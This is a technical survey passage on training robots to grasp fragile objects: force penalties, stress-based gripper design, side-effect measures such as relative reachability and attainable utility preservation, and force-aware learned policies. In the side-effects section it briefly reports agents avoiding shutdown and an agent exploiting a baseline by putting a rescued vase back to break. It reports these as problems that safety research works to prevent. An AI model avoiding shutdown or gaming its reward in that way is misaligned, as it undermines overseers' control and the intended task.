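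A simulator could instead give each cup a random strength and apply the full penalty of 100 whenever one breaks. The average penalty would be the same, but a 5 N grip breaks only about one cup in 1,600, so the policy would need a great many grasps to learn the difference between 5 N and a slightly higher force. A penalty based on the probability of breakage provides that information on every grasp.

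### How a force penalty can teach a robot to avoid contact

A force penalty can teach a robot to avoid touching an object at all, because a robot that makes no contact incurs no penalty. Suppose that early in training one contact in 1,000 completes the task and receives a reward of 1, while every contact incurs a penalty of 0.01. Each contact then loses 0.009 on average, so training steers the policy away from contact. A skilled policy that succeeded nine times in ten would gain 0.89 per contact, but this robot never gets enough practice to become that skilled.

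Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand. The hand earned a reward for pressing a block with more than 5 N. With that reward alone, it learned quickly but hit the block hard. The researchers then added a penalty for the rise in force m between time steps:

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{-2(m-2)}}$$

The penalty is small for small rises in force. It is 5.0 for a jump from 0 to 5 N in one step, but totals 0.6 when the force rises by 1 N in each of five steps. With this penalty and no other change, the hand learned to avoid the block.

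Their remedy was to reward curiosity about the penalty. A group of neural networks predicts the penalty for each action, and the hand receives a small extra reward when the outcome is surprising. This reward is smaller when the penalty is large, which encourages the hand to explore light touches more than hard ones. With this addition, the hand learned to build up force gradually, as quickly as it had learned the task without any penalty. Ordinary curiosity, which rewards surprising movements of the hand and block, worked less well because the hand explored unusual finger positions with little contact.

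In a harder version, the block "broke" if the force rose by more than 3 N in one step. Breaking it ended the attempt with a reward of –0.5, while success earned 5. A policy trained with only these rewards failed to learn, because it broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Adding the force penalty helped, and combining it with curiosity about the penalty helped most. On a real Shadow hand, this combination also learned the fragile task more consistently than the alternatives, over three training runs of 25,000 steps each.

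The real block was foam with a force sensor, so nothing could break. Its simulated fragility also differed from a cup's, since it could withstand any force that built up slowly. Under the penalty above, squeezing up to 30 N in steps of 1 N incurs a total penalty of 3.6, less than that for a single jump to 5 N. A robot trained this way could therefore crush a cup if it squeezed gradually. Huang and colleagues say that the penalty should ideally reflect the probability of damage, but they lacked the data to estimate it.

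There are other ways to keep the robot from avoiding contact:

- Charge only above a threshold, as Noseworthy and colleagues do, so that light contact is free.
- Start from a policy that can already do the task, for instance one trained on demonstrations, so that it finds the reward before the penalties put it off.
- Keep a strong reward for the outcome. In a controlled comparison, *RLVP* (2026) found that a penalty with no outcome reward reduced success to zero in every training run, a failure it calls the inaction trap. The most reliable remedy there combined the penalty with credit for doing the right thing and demonstrations of compliant behaviour.
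- Make the task itself a constraint. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero and expresses the whole objective as constraints. A robot that leaves the cup on the table would then violate one of them.

The builder should still let the robot leave the cup alone, but with a separate penalty for doing so, as in the section on force limits.

### FORGE: giving the policy a threshold

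Noseworthy and colleagues trained policies in simulation to insert a peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut, with errors of up to 5 mm in the estimated position of the fixed part. The policy receives a force threshold as an input that varies during training, so a user can change it later without retraining. Training also varies friction, mass and the arm's stiffness. The policy isn't given these values and has to adjust to them using the measured forces.

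Each row of this table covers 45 trials on a real Franka arm. The arm had the same stiffness in the trials with the penalty as in the "same arm" rows.

| Task | Training | Success | Mean force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | With force penalty | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Peg | No penalty, same arm | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
| Peg | No penalty, softer arm | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |
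| Gear | With force penalty | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Gear | No penalty, same arm | 73% | 9.5 N | 15.7 N |
| Gear | No penalty, softer arm | 82% | 6.5 N | 11.0 N |

The penalty halved the mean force on the peg but reduced the peak force by only 23%. On the gear, it reduced the peak by 4%. A softer arm without the penalty had lower peaks on both tasks but failed more often. The penalty's clearest benefit was therefore a higher success rate at moderate force. In the nut task, policies trained without the penalty always let the nut slip out of the gripper.

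Noseworthy and colleagues report that their policy stayed within a 7.5 N threshold across a range of arm stiffnesses, but they compared the threshold with the mean force. If they used the same threshold for the trials in the table, the average peak force was 1.7 to 2 times the threshold. Peaks that high may be acceptable for a steel nut but not for a cup that breaks at 8 N.

The robot can also search for a suitable threshold. It starts at 7.5 N and adds 5 N after each attempt that it doesn't recognise as successful. In nine of ten searches on a plastic buckle that needed 15 N, the robot inserted the buckle on the third attempt, with the threshold at 17.5 N. In the other search, it inserted the buckle with the threshold at 12.5 N, which means that the policy exceeded the threshold. In two searches, the robot didn't recognise that it had inserted the buckle.

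When an object may be fragile, this search needs a maximum force, because failure at one force doesn't mean the object can withstand more. The starting threshold already exceeds the cracked cup's 6 N limit, so the builder should begin lower, use smaller steps and stop at the object's force limit.

A single threshold also can't suit every phase of a task. When the buckle's starting position varied more, success fell to six in ten even with a high enough threshold, because the buckle slipped in the gripper during contact. Noseworthy and colleagues suggest that the robot use little force until the parts line up and then push hard. A robot carrying a cup similarly needs one force limit for gripping the wall and another for setting the cup down.

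### Penalising stress inside a simulated object

Objects fail because of stress, the force per unit area inside the material, and the same grip force can cause very different stresses depending on the shape of the fingers. A real robot can't measure stress inside an object, but a simulator can calculate it. Ikemura, Dong and Pokorny (2026), in *Latent Diffeomorphic Co-Design of End-Effectors for Deformable and Fragile Object Manipulation*, used it to choose the shape of a gripper's fingers and the way the robot uses them at the same time. They gave each design the score

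$$J=\lambda_p q_{\text{progress}}+\lambda_s q_{\text{success}}-\lambda_m\bar\sigma-\lambda_x\sigma^{\max}$$

where σ̄ is the stress averaged over the object and σ^max is the stress at its most heavily loaded points. Both are taken near their highest values during the attempt, so a brief spike counts. The optimiser tried many finger shapes on simulated jelly and fish fillets and kept those that scored well.

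This table compares the resulting fingers with a standard gripper's flat ones in simulated grasps.

| Jelly shape | Success, flat fingers | Success, optimised fingers | Change in peak stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 63% | 97% | –1% |
| Triangular prism | 12% | 73% | +37% |
| Large cube | 18% | 51% | –36% |

A weakness of adding success and stress together is that a design can make up for more stress by succeeding more often, as happened with the prism. The flat fingers rarely held the prism, which may also explain their low stress. In fillet scooping, a success added 200 points, while 1,000 units of stress near the peak subtracted only 2. The score has no term for the stress at which the jelly or fillet would tear, so it does not distinguish a harmless increase in stress from one that causes a break.

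Ikemura and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the shape and movement together. A strong stress penalty made the robot avoid the object. After they weakened the penalty, the robot gripped too tightly and held the cylinder in only 4% of trials.

Their own method counted stress only in successful attempts. This stopped a design from scoring well by not touching the jelly, but it also meant that crushing the jelly and dropping it was penalised no more than leaving it alone. For a cup, the builder should count damage in every attempt and rely on the reward for success to discourage the robot from avoiding the cup.

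On a real arm, the optimised fingers lifted jelly cylinders in all nine trials, and fingers from a different optimiser lifted them in five of nine. One jelly broke in each set of trials. Both optimisers used the same score, so the trials compare ways of searching for a finger shape and don't show how much the stress penalty reduced damage.

### Measuring lasting change

The penalties described so far require the builder to say what counts as damage. AI safety researchers have tried to penalise lasting changes in general, so that a robot told only to cross a room would avoid breaking a vase on the way.

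Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world x to another state y:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

N is the number of steps the journey takes under policy π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. R is 0 if the agent can never reach y. Relative reachability compares the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

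$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

This is the average loss of access across all possible states. The agent's reward is the task reward minus β times d.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward it could still collect under function i after taking action a in state s. Attainable utility preservation compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

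$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

A broken vase is useless for every goal that needs a vase, so breaking it changes many of these values at once. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because Turner and colleagues also want to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, small simulations in which the agent moves one square at a time. An agent without a penalty took the shortest route and pushed a box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved. An agent penalised by either measure took a slightly longer route and left the box movable. Turner and colleagues' full method passed all five of their tests, while relative reachability passed three and an agent with no penalty passed two. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the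 side effect in the box test.

The baseline against which a penalty measures change affects how an agent behaves. In one test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed the incentive to put the vase back.

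Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as being switched off, which causes problems if the robot is already holding a vase. If the gripper opens when it loses power, the vase also falls and breaks in this baseline, so crushing it adds no penalty. The researchers give a similar example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. A gripper's baseline should instead be to hold still and keep its current grip.

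### Applying both measures to a vase

Suppose a robot has to move a vase from a shelf to a table, and its planned grip would break a brittle vase but not a sturdy one. In a simple model, the vase is either intact or broken and either on the shelf or on the table, which gives four states. Once the vase is broken, the robot can't reach the two intact states, so relative reachability with γ = 1 gives a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5.

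If the model leaves out breakage, it has only two states, and the robot can always move the vase back. The penalty is then zero whether the robot grips with 5 N or 50 N. Common simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, so a model learned in one would leave out breakage.

Learning from experience doesn't prevent the first break. Krakovna and colleagues' agent estimates reachability from the changes it has already observed, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It has 10,000 training attempts, so it can put a box in the corner many times while it learns. A robot that has handled only sturdy vases has no record of a break, and a brittle vase that looks identical counts as the same state, so the robot is penalised only after it breaks one.

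The model must therefore include the object's strength as a hidden part of the state, with a prior over its values. If the robot estimates a 20% chance that the vase is brittle, the expected relative reachability penalty is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If it plans only for the most likely case, a sturdy vase, the penalty is zero. If it plans for the worst case, the penalty is 0.5 no matter how unlikely brittleness is.

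For the cups, averaging gives the same result as the expected-cost rule. A 10 N grip breaks 1.7% of them, so with β = 200 the penalty is 200 × 0.5 × 0.017, or 1.7, the same as when the builder set the penalty for a break at 100. But the measure doesn't set sensible penalties. It assigns 0.5 to breaking either an heirloom or a jam jar, because each break makes half of all states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, but this requires someone to say what is valuable.

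Another difficulty with attainable utility preservation is that the result depends on where the averaging happens. For example, two auxiliary goals might be having the vase on the table and having it on the shelf. Each goal is worth 1 if the vase is already in place, 0.8 if the robot still has to move it gently, and 0 if it is broken. If the robot leaves the vase on the shelf, the goals are worth 0.8 and 1. If it moves a sturdy vase to the table, they are worth 1 and 0.8. If it breaks the vase, both are worth 0.

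| What the robot believes | Penalty for moving the vase, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|
| Certainly sturdy, or no breakage in the model | 0.22 |
| 20% chance of brittle, averaging the goals' values first | 0.20 |
| 20% chance of brittle, averaging the penalties | 0.38 |
| Certainly brittle | 1.00 |

Averaging the values before taking the absolute difference gives a slightly smaller penalty for moving a vase that may break than for moving one that can't. The value of the table goal rises if the vase is sturdy and falls to zero if it is brittle, and these changes cancel out in the average. Turner and colleagues' Q-values are averages over outcomes, so the standard formula averages first whenever the model treats strength as random. The builder should instead calculate the penalty for each possible strength and then average the results.

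### What robots have tested since 2025

Nobody appears to have tested relative reachability or attainable utility preservation on a physical or simulated robot since 2025. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that computing relative reachability exactly is impractical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every pair of states.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty weight λ during use to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes, so a builder might not have to guess the weight. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only harmful changes relative to doing nothing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses a gridworld with a box that can get stuck in a corner.

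Some robot tests cover side effects without using these penalties. In *LEAF* (2026), a robot has to put a bottle of ketchup in a basket and leave everything else exactly where it was, but lifting the bottle knocks a box out of place. The robot can put the box back, so the task tests whether it repairs a change rather than whether it avoids an irreversible one.

The closest robot study of lasting damage uses an explicit damage model. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every simulated object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when the load on it exceeds a threshold:

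$$\text{damage}_t=\Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon_t-\mathcal E,\,0)$$

Here ε is a weighted sum of the contact forces, with separate weights for impacts and sustained pressure. A brittle object has a low threshold 𝓔 and a high rate Λ, so a single overload can reduce its health to zero. The model also covers heat and spilled liquid. The training reward is the task reward minus a multiple of the damage.

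In simulation, this penalty improved two policies that had already learned from demonstrations. It raised the share of attempts that completed the task safely from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box among fragile objects, and from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate went from almost no safe completions to over 80%, so avoidance didn't prevent it from learning that task.

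Balaji and colleagues tested a different use of the damage score on a real arm. They trained one policy on demonstrations recorded without damage feedback and another on a larger set with the damaging demonstrations removed. Over 20 trials each, the first policy behaved unsafely in 75% and the second in 15%, with similar rates of task completion. Unsafe behaviour meant knocking over fragile objects or spilling water on a laptop, so these trials provide little evidence about squeezing a cup too hard.

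Training in simulation avoids damaging real objects. *Models Matter* (2026) shows parts that a robot damaged or destroyed during reinforcement learning on real hardware. Worn tips changed the friction and clearance of the task, which biased what the robot learned afterwards.

Balaji and colleagues' model needs a person to set each object's damage threshold, so it doesn't by itself represent hidden fragility. A builder could draw each simulated cup's threshold from the prior and hide it from the policy. Two cups that look the same would then break at different forces during training, as real cups do.

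## How learned policies acquire gentle probing and force control

A policy trained on simulated cups with hidden differences in strength may learn by itself to touch each cup lightly before gripping it, whereas Han programmed that touch into his gripper. The policy will learn this only if touching first earns more reward than gripping straight away.

### When a light touch is worth learning

In the tap example from the section on probing, tapping a cup first lowered the expected loss from about 4.7 to 3.0 per cup, with a break and a drop each costing 100. Reinforcement learning can find a saving like this under four conditions:

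- Strength varies among cups that look alike. If every thin cup has a visibly thin rim, the policy will learn to look at rims. If all cups are equally strong, it will learn a single force.
- A break is expensive and permanent. With a drop still costing 100, the tap becomes useless once a break costs less than about 8, because 20 N is then the best force whatever the tap reveals. And if the robot can swap a broken cup for a new one at no loss, squeezing hard is the quickest way to find out which cups are weak.
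- Touch carries information about strength. The builder has to decide what a weak cup feels or sounds like in the simulator, and a wrong choice teaches a false cue. If the simulated weak cups are softer, the policy will learn to squeeze stiff cups hard, and a cracked ceramic cup is stiff.
- The policy has memory. The tap is over before the grip begins, so a policy that receives only the current reading can't use the result.

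Even then, the reduction in loss is hard to find by trial and error because breaks and drops are rare. To tell an average loss of 3.0 from one of 4.7 with reasonable confidence, the robot needs roughly 1,100 grasps with the tap and as many without, and it would break or drop about 85 cups. Early in training, the policy also hasn't yet learned to use the tap's result, so the tap only adds time. These difficulties are a strong reason to train in simulation.

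If touch carries no information but breaks are heavily penalized, the policy will learn to use the single force with the lowest average loss, which is 10 N in this example. It will grip cracked and sound cups the same way, even though it seems careful.

### A teacher that knows and a student that has to find out

Learning to grasp and learning to infer hidden properties at the same time is difficult, so researchers often separate the two. They first train a teacher policy that receives the hidden properties directly, then train a student to do the same job without them. The usual steps are:

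1. The simulator runs many copies of the task and draws new hidden properties at every restart. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) varies the object's size, mass, friction and centre of mass, partly so that the student has something to infer.
2. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning, with the hidden properties as an extra input. A small network compresses them into a short list of numbers z. In *Tactile In-Hand Object Rotation* (2026), the list has eight numbers.
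3. The student receives a recent history of joint positions, commands and touch readings instead, and a second network turns this history into an estimate ẑ. The same study uses the last 30 time steps.
4. The student controls the simulated robot, so that it meets the consequences of its own mistakes, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation.
5. The student runs on the real robot, where nobody can supply z.

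In simplified form, the student's training minimises

$$L = \|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2 + \|a_t^{\text{student}} - a_t^{\text{teacher}}\|^2$$

where a is the action. The history gives the student its memory.

*Why Look at It at All?* (2026) trained a multifingered hand in this general way to grasp objects without a camera. The teacher practised in 9,000 simulated scenes, 500 for each of 18 objects. The simulator varied the object's position by up to 3 cm either way and its friction coefficient from 0.7 to 1.3, along with its mass, the strength of the motors and random pushes. The student received only the hand's joint readings and the force on each fingertip in one direction. It learned by copying the teacher's successful grasps and had no separate estimate ẑ.

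*TactileLab* (2026) uses a teacher policy that receives the object's mass, friction, size and motion, along with the random forces that disturb it. The student policy estimates a compressed version of this information from the history of joint positions, actions and touch readings from sensors that also register sideways force.

Neither study includes breaking strength among the hidden properties, and adding it would take more than appending one number to the list. An object's mass and friction affect the touch readings in any lift, so the student gets evidence about them without deliberate probing. But a cup's strength may not affect the readings in an ordinary grasp until the cup breaks. If the history contains no evidence of strength, the student can do no better than estimate the average strength for every cup.

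Some student policies have no sense of touch. The student in *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) works from the object's known shape and tracked position, without the teacher's touch and contact information. That may be enough to hold an object securely, but this kind of student could not learn to probe a cup by tapping it and listening.

Forces in the simulator must also match forces on the robot. If the real fingers press 20% harder than the simulated ones, a grip the policy learned as 5 N becomes 6 N, which is enough to break the cracked cup. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reduces this error by applying a range of forces to each fingertip, both real and simulated, and matching motor current to contact force. *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) trains a student without touch or motor feedback because the simulated signals weren't accurate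 enough. It then adds a module on the real hand that uses touch to correct the hand's movements.

### Why copying an expert falls short

A teacher policy that receives each cup's strength as an input never needs to tap a cup to test it. In the running example, it would immediately grip a thin cup with 5 N and a sound one with 20 N. The student policy learns from these forces without receiving the strength values that explain them.

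If the student can't tell the cups apart, minimising the squared error makes it output the average of the teacher's forces. With 5% thin cups, that is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 20, or 19.25 N, which breaks practically every thin cup and gives an expected loss of about 5.5 per cup. Many current policies use diffusion or flow matching, which reproduce the spread of the demonstrations instead of their average. Such a student would grip a random 5% of the cups with 5 N and the rest with 20 N, for an expected loss of about 6.2. Both ways of copying the teacher do worse than gripping every cup with 10 N, which has an expected loss of 4.7.

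Human demonstrators cause the same problem. Someone who knows a cup is cracked will grip it gently from the start, and the recording will show a gentle grip with no visible cause.

One remedy is to let the student keep learning from its own results. In *Learning Dexterous Grasping from Sparse Taxonomy Guidance* (2026), the student first imitates the teacher and then switches to reinforcement learning. During that second stage, a separate network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic can still use the hidden information because the robot doesn't need the critic after training. *RobustDexGrasp* (2025) also moves from imitation to exploration, to help its student cope with disturbances. If training included a penalty for breaking cups, which nobody in these studies tried, this second stage could reward a tap that the teacher never made.

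When collecting human demonstrations, the builder can mix cracked and intact cups without telling the demonstrators which are which, so they have to probe and the recordings include the probing. The demonstrators also need to feel or hear what the robot touches. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) turned force-sensor readings into tones in the operator's headphones, with a different pitch for each direction and a higher volume for more force. *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma et al., 2026) used a control arm that pushes back on the operator's hand.

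One task in *ForceVLA2* suggests that a robot can learn to search by touch from such recordings. The robot has to find and pick up a plate in a box of sand, and the demonstrations contain mostly gentle forces in all directions, which Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues interpret as probing. The trained robot retrieved the plate in 7 of 20 trials. Without force readings in the part of the network that combines sensory inputs, it never succeeded. However, the trials didn't test whether the robot could tell a weak plate from a strong one.

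### Where force enters a vision-language-action model

Most recent work on force in learned policies adds force data to vision-language-action models. These models usually combine a large vision-language model, which processes the images and instruction, with a smaller action network, which turns the result into motion. Either part can take force data as input.

*ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds force readings after the vision-language model. In one comparison, the model without force succeeded 45% of the time. Feeding force into the vision-language model through a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a selector that chooses among them, cut success to zero. Placing the same kind of module after the vision-language model raised success to 80%. The paper attributes the failure to disturbing what the large model had already learned from images and text. In *ForceVLA2*,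 feeding force into the vision-language model likewise gave an average success rate of 5%, compared with 66% for the final design.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, also feed touch into the action network of their model, TaF-VLA. Its sensors film the deformation of a soft fingertip from inside. They built a machine that presses matching objects onto a touch sensor and force sensors at the same time, and collected over ten million paired frames. They trained a network to encode each touch recording and its matching force record similarly.

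*FD-VLA* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds force into the vision-language model, but freezes that model and keeps the force input from affecting how it processes images and words. The force input is predicted because the robot has no force sensor during operation.

| Model | Force signal and where it enters | Output | Recent touch it can use | How often it reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceVLA | Estimated force at the hand, after the vision-language model | Hand pose and gripper width | Current reading | Once per planned sequence of actions |
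| ForceVLA2 | Wrist sensor, into the action network | Change in hand pose, and contact force | Current reading, plus a label for the stage of the task | 15 times a second |
| TaF-VLA | Fingertip touch, into the action network | Robot motion | Five frames | Once per planned sequence |
| FAVLA | Wrist sensor, into both parts | Change in hand pose, and gripper width | Ten readings | 13.5 to 25.8 times a second |
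| FD-VLA | Prediction from images and robot state, into the vision-language model | Robot motion | None | Once per planned sequence |

Only ForceVLA2 outputs a force. The others have to produce the right force indirectly, through a position, which is hardest with stiff objects.

A sensor at the wrist also can't measure how hard the gripper squeezes. When two fingers each press on a cup with 5 N, they push in opposite directions, so their forces cancel before they reach the wrist. The sensor registers the cup's weight and the force of any bump against another object. ForceVLA, ForceVLA2 and FAVLA can therefore help a robot set a cup down gently, but of the five models only TaF-VLA senses grip directly.

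None of the five has much memory for touch. TaF-VLA uses five frames from a touch sensor that records 30 a second, so it covers about a sixth of a second. Even that short history helped. With a single frame, its success fell from 60% to 27% at wiping a whiteboard and from 53% to 27% at slicing jelly, because the policy can't distinguish a steady grip from one that is starting to slip using only one frame. But if a robot taps a cup, moves its fingers into place and then grips, the frames that recorded the tap will be long gone by the time it grips.

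### How much the force signal helps

The table gives each model's average success over all its real-robot tasks, next to the same kind of base model without force.

| Model | Tasks | Trials | Success | Base model without force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceVLA | 5 | 85 | 60.5% | 37.3% |
| ForceVLA2 | 5 | 100 | 66.0% | 18.0% |
| TaF-VLA | 7 | 105 | 64.8% | 37.1% |
| FAVLA | 5 | 120 | 88.8% | 43.1% |
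| FD-VLA | 3 | 90 | 61.1% | 23.3% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differ. ForceVLA, for example, scored 60.5% in its developers' tests, 35% in the tests for ForceVLA2 and 69.6% in those for FAVLA.

Measuring force accounts for only part of the gain. When Yu and colleagues added raw force readings to the base model, success rose only from 37.3% to 40.2%. The way the network combines the signals seems to matter more, and FD-VLA gained 38 points without a force sensor. A higher success rate on contact tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy responds to measured force.

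Peak force is more informative, and Li, Tang and colleagues measured it at the wrist. When mounting a gear, FAVLA reached an average peak of 7.6 N, compared with 10.9 N for ForceVLA and 12.5 N for the base model. The three were closer when flipping a cardboard box, at 10.9, 12.6 and 12.8 N respectively.

FAVLA mainly aims to react faster when contact is about to change. Its vision-language model predicts how much the force will vary in the near future, and the action network then updates its plan one to four times before the large model runs again. Peak force on the gear was 8.5 N when the network always updated four times and 9.2 N when it updated only once. The base model's peak was 12.5 N, so most of the reduction came from other parts of the design, and the scheduling contributed about another newton.

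If the contact force rises by 20 N per second, it grows by 1.5 N between updates at FAVLA's slowest rate and by 0.8 N at its fastest. Huang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that TaF-VLA is prone to failure when the force spikes as the robot slices jelly, because the policy plans a long sequence of actions before its next observation. All of these models still need a fast, lower-level limit on contact force.

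### What FD-VLA can know without a force sensor

FD-VLA learns to predict force from camera images and the robot's own state. During training, a real sensor supplies the target, and the network minimises the squared difference between its prediction and an encoded version of the measured force. The best possible prediction is then

$$\hat f = \mathbb{E}[\,f \mid \text{images},\ \text{robot state}\,]$$

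which is the average (encoded) force in all the training situations that looked like the present one.

The policy therefore makes the same prediction for two cups that look the same when the robot is in the same state, even if one cup is cracked on the inside. The prediction can differ only after the images or the robot's state change. Such changes include a dented paper wall and possibly the small lag that appears when an object pushes back on a soft arm.

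A real force sensor wouldn't reveal that crack before the cup broke either. But FD-VLA lacks the evidence that touch can provide, such as a slight slip, an unexpected weight or a soft object starting to yield out of sight.

Oddly, FD-VLA did better with predicted force than with measured force. It succeeded in 55 of 90 trials with the prediction and in 46 of 90 with real readings fed into the same module. The difference could be chance, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that raw readings are noisy and drift, whereas the prediction keeps only what matters for the task. This is plausible for their tasks, which were wiping a whiteboard, pressing an emergency button and inserting a plug. These look much the same every time, so the usual force is nearly always right. When fragility is hidden, however, the robot needs to notice the rare cup that differs from the average, and a network that smooths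 away unusual readings could remove the only warning.

Builders can reasonably use a predicted force to improve a policy's movements, but they should never use it as input to a force cap, because the cap has to respond to the actual force.

### A low-cost gripper that learns force directly

In *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper*, Kang, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a gripper to choose its force. They first built their own gripper, because many commercial ones can't press gently enough. The lowest force they list for the widely used Franka Hand is 30 N. Their gripper costs about $150 and covers 0.45 to 45 N in steps of about 0.2 N.

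The gripper's motors pull its fingers along rails with toothed belts. Friction in the drive makes the force depend on whether the gripper is tightening or loosening. When the gripper was calibrated only while tightening, a 5 N command produced 4.06 N during loosening. Calibrating each direction separately reduced the average error to within 7%.

The operator records demonstrations by putting two fingers into rings attached to a motor. The motor resists like a spring and measures the operator's force, which the gripper reproduces. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks. They list a range of forces and define a stable grasp for each task.

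| Task | Force range | Stable grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a potato chip | 0.9–1.8 N | No slip or crack |
| Pick up tofu | 2.0–5.0 N | No slip or breakage, deformation below 18% |
| Pick up a bag of milk | 1.0–3.0 N | No slip or leak |
| Pick up a cherry tomato | 0.5–7.0 N | No slip or damage, deformation below 23% |
| Harvest a cherry tomato | 2.0–5.0 N | No slip or damage, deformation below 23% |
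| Transfer liquid with a dropper | 0.8–3.0 N | No slip, drop or spill |

Deformation here is how much the gripper compresses the object after first contact, as a share of the object's width. The researchers judged damage by eye and counted any visible crack, lasting deformation, spill or drop as a failure. They were more lenient with chips, which counted as broken only if visible fragments came off, not if the edge crumbled. Inspection by eye would also miss a bruise that appears on a tomato a day later.

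These ranges don't transfer to other grippers. Han's gripper destroyed tofu at 2 N, the bottom of the range here. The tofu, the finger pads and the contact area may all have differed.

The learned system, RETAF, has two policies. A slow one uses the cameras to move the arm and controls when the gripper opens or closes. Once it commands the gripper to close, a small, fast policy sets the grip force more than 80 times a second, using a wrist camera and a fingertip touch sensor. The fast policy learns by imitation, minimising the squared difference between its force and the demonstrator's.

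Each version of the system made 180 attempts, 30 per task. The table shows the share that ended in a stable grasp. The two comparison methods use a single policy for the arm and the gripper, and ViTac-MAE adds a touch network pretrained on other touch data.

| Method | Policy sets gripper position | Policy sets force |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy with touch | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| ViTac-MAE | 27.2% | 32.8% |
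| RETAF | 36.1% | 59.4% |

Setting force worked better than setting position for every method. A policy that set position tended to leave the gripper too wide, so the object slipped. The ordinary diffusion policy tended to squeeze too hard when it set force, because it reacted to touch too slowly.

In further tests on three of the tasks, RETAF achieved a stable grasp in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% without touch and 27% when the force policy ran at only 5 updates a second. When RETAF set the force for π0.5, a vision-language-action model, the model picked up a cherry tomato in nine of ten trials, up from two.

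Even at 80 updates a second, the grip doesn't respond instantly, because the gripper takes about 50 ms to act. If the force rises by 20 N per second, it grows by about 1.2 N before a correction takes effect. That is more than the full width of the chip's force range, so the fingers still have to close slowly.

This is the most useful of the designs here for a builder whose robot handles fragile but familiar objects. It measures contact at the fingers, outputs a force and corrects it quickly, and its force policy can run beneath an existing arm policy. An upper limit on the output force would be easy to add, but someone would have to supply it, because the policy learns what demonstrators usually did and does not estimate when the object will break.

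### Hidden fragility or familiar fragile objects

A policy adapts to hidden fragility if it uses less force on a weak object than on a strong one that looks the same, and does so before the weak one breaks. None of these studies reports this.

Kang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a learned policy can adjust to fragility it can't see. They point out that a cherry tomato looks almost the same after two days of softening but needs a different gripper width, and that a policy that sets force instead of width can handle both more easily. However, they don't report separate results for firm and soft tomatoes. Their method, RETAF, picked up two kinds of chip it had never handled in 37% of 60 trials, compared with 2% for the diffusion policy with touch. But the new chips differed visibly in shape, size and surface, and the researchers don't say whether these chips were weaker. The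 force policy also uses only the current image and touch reading, so it can't use what an earlier probe revealed. The result shows that fast feedback from touch helps with unfamiliar objects of a familiar kind.

TaF-VLA's results with chocolate are even weaker evidence. It moved the chocolate undamaged in 14 of 15 trials, and the same base model without touch did so in 11. Huang, Lin and colleagues themselves conclude that vision is nearly enough when an object needs only a gentle, bounded force. They also had a language model describe properties such as the object's fragility, then rewrite the training instructions with phrases such as "gently secure". The policy's instructions therefore included information about fragility that a robot handling a cracked cup would have to discover for itself.

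Their jelly task comes closer to requiring discovery, because the robot has to slice jelly lying on a balloon and stop when the blade reaches the rubber. TaF-VLA did this in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 2 for the model without touch. It responded to a change in stiffness at a depth it couldn't judge well by sight. But every trial had a balloon under the jelly, so the policy had to find where the fragile object was, not whether there was one.

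FAVLA, however, pressed harder on unfamiliar objects in tests. Its average peak force rose from 7.6 to 13.6 N with a smaller gear than in training, and from 10.9 to 15.2 N when it had to flip a more slippery object. The new shapes may have required some of the extra force. Still, a robot should press more lightly on unfamiliar objects when they may be fragile in ways it can't detect, and FAVLA's training did not reward this.

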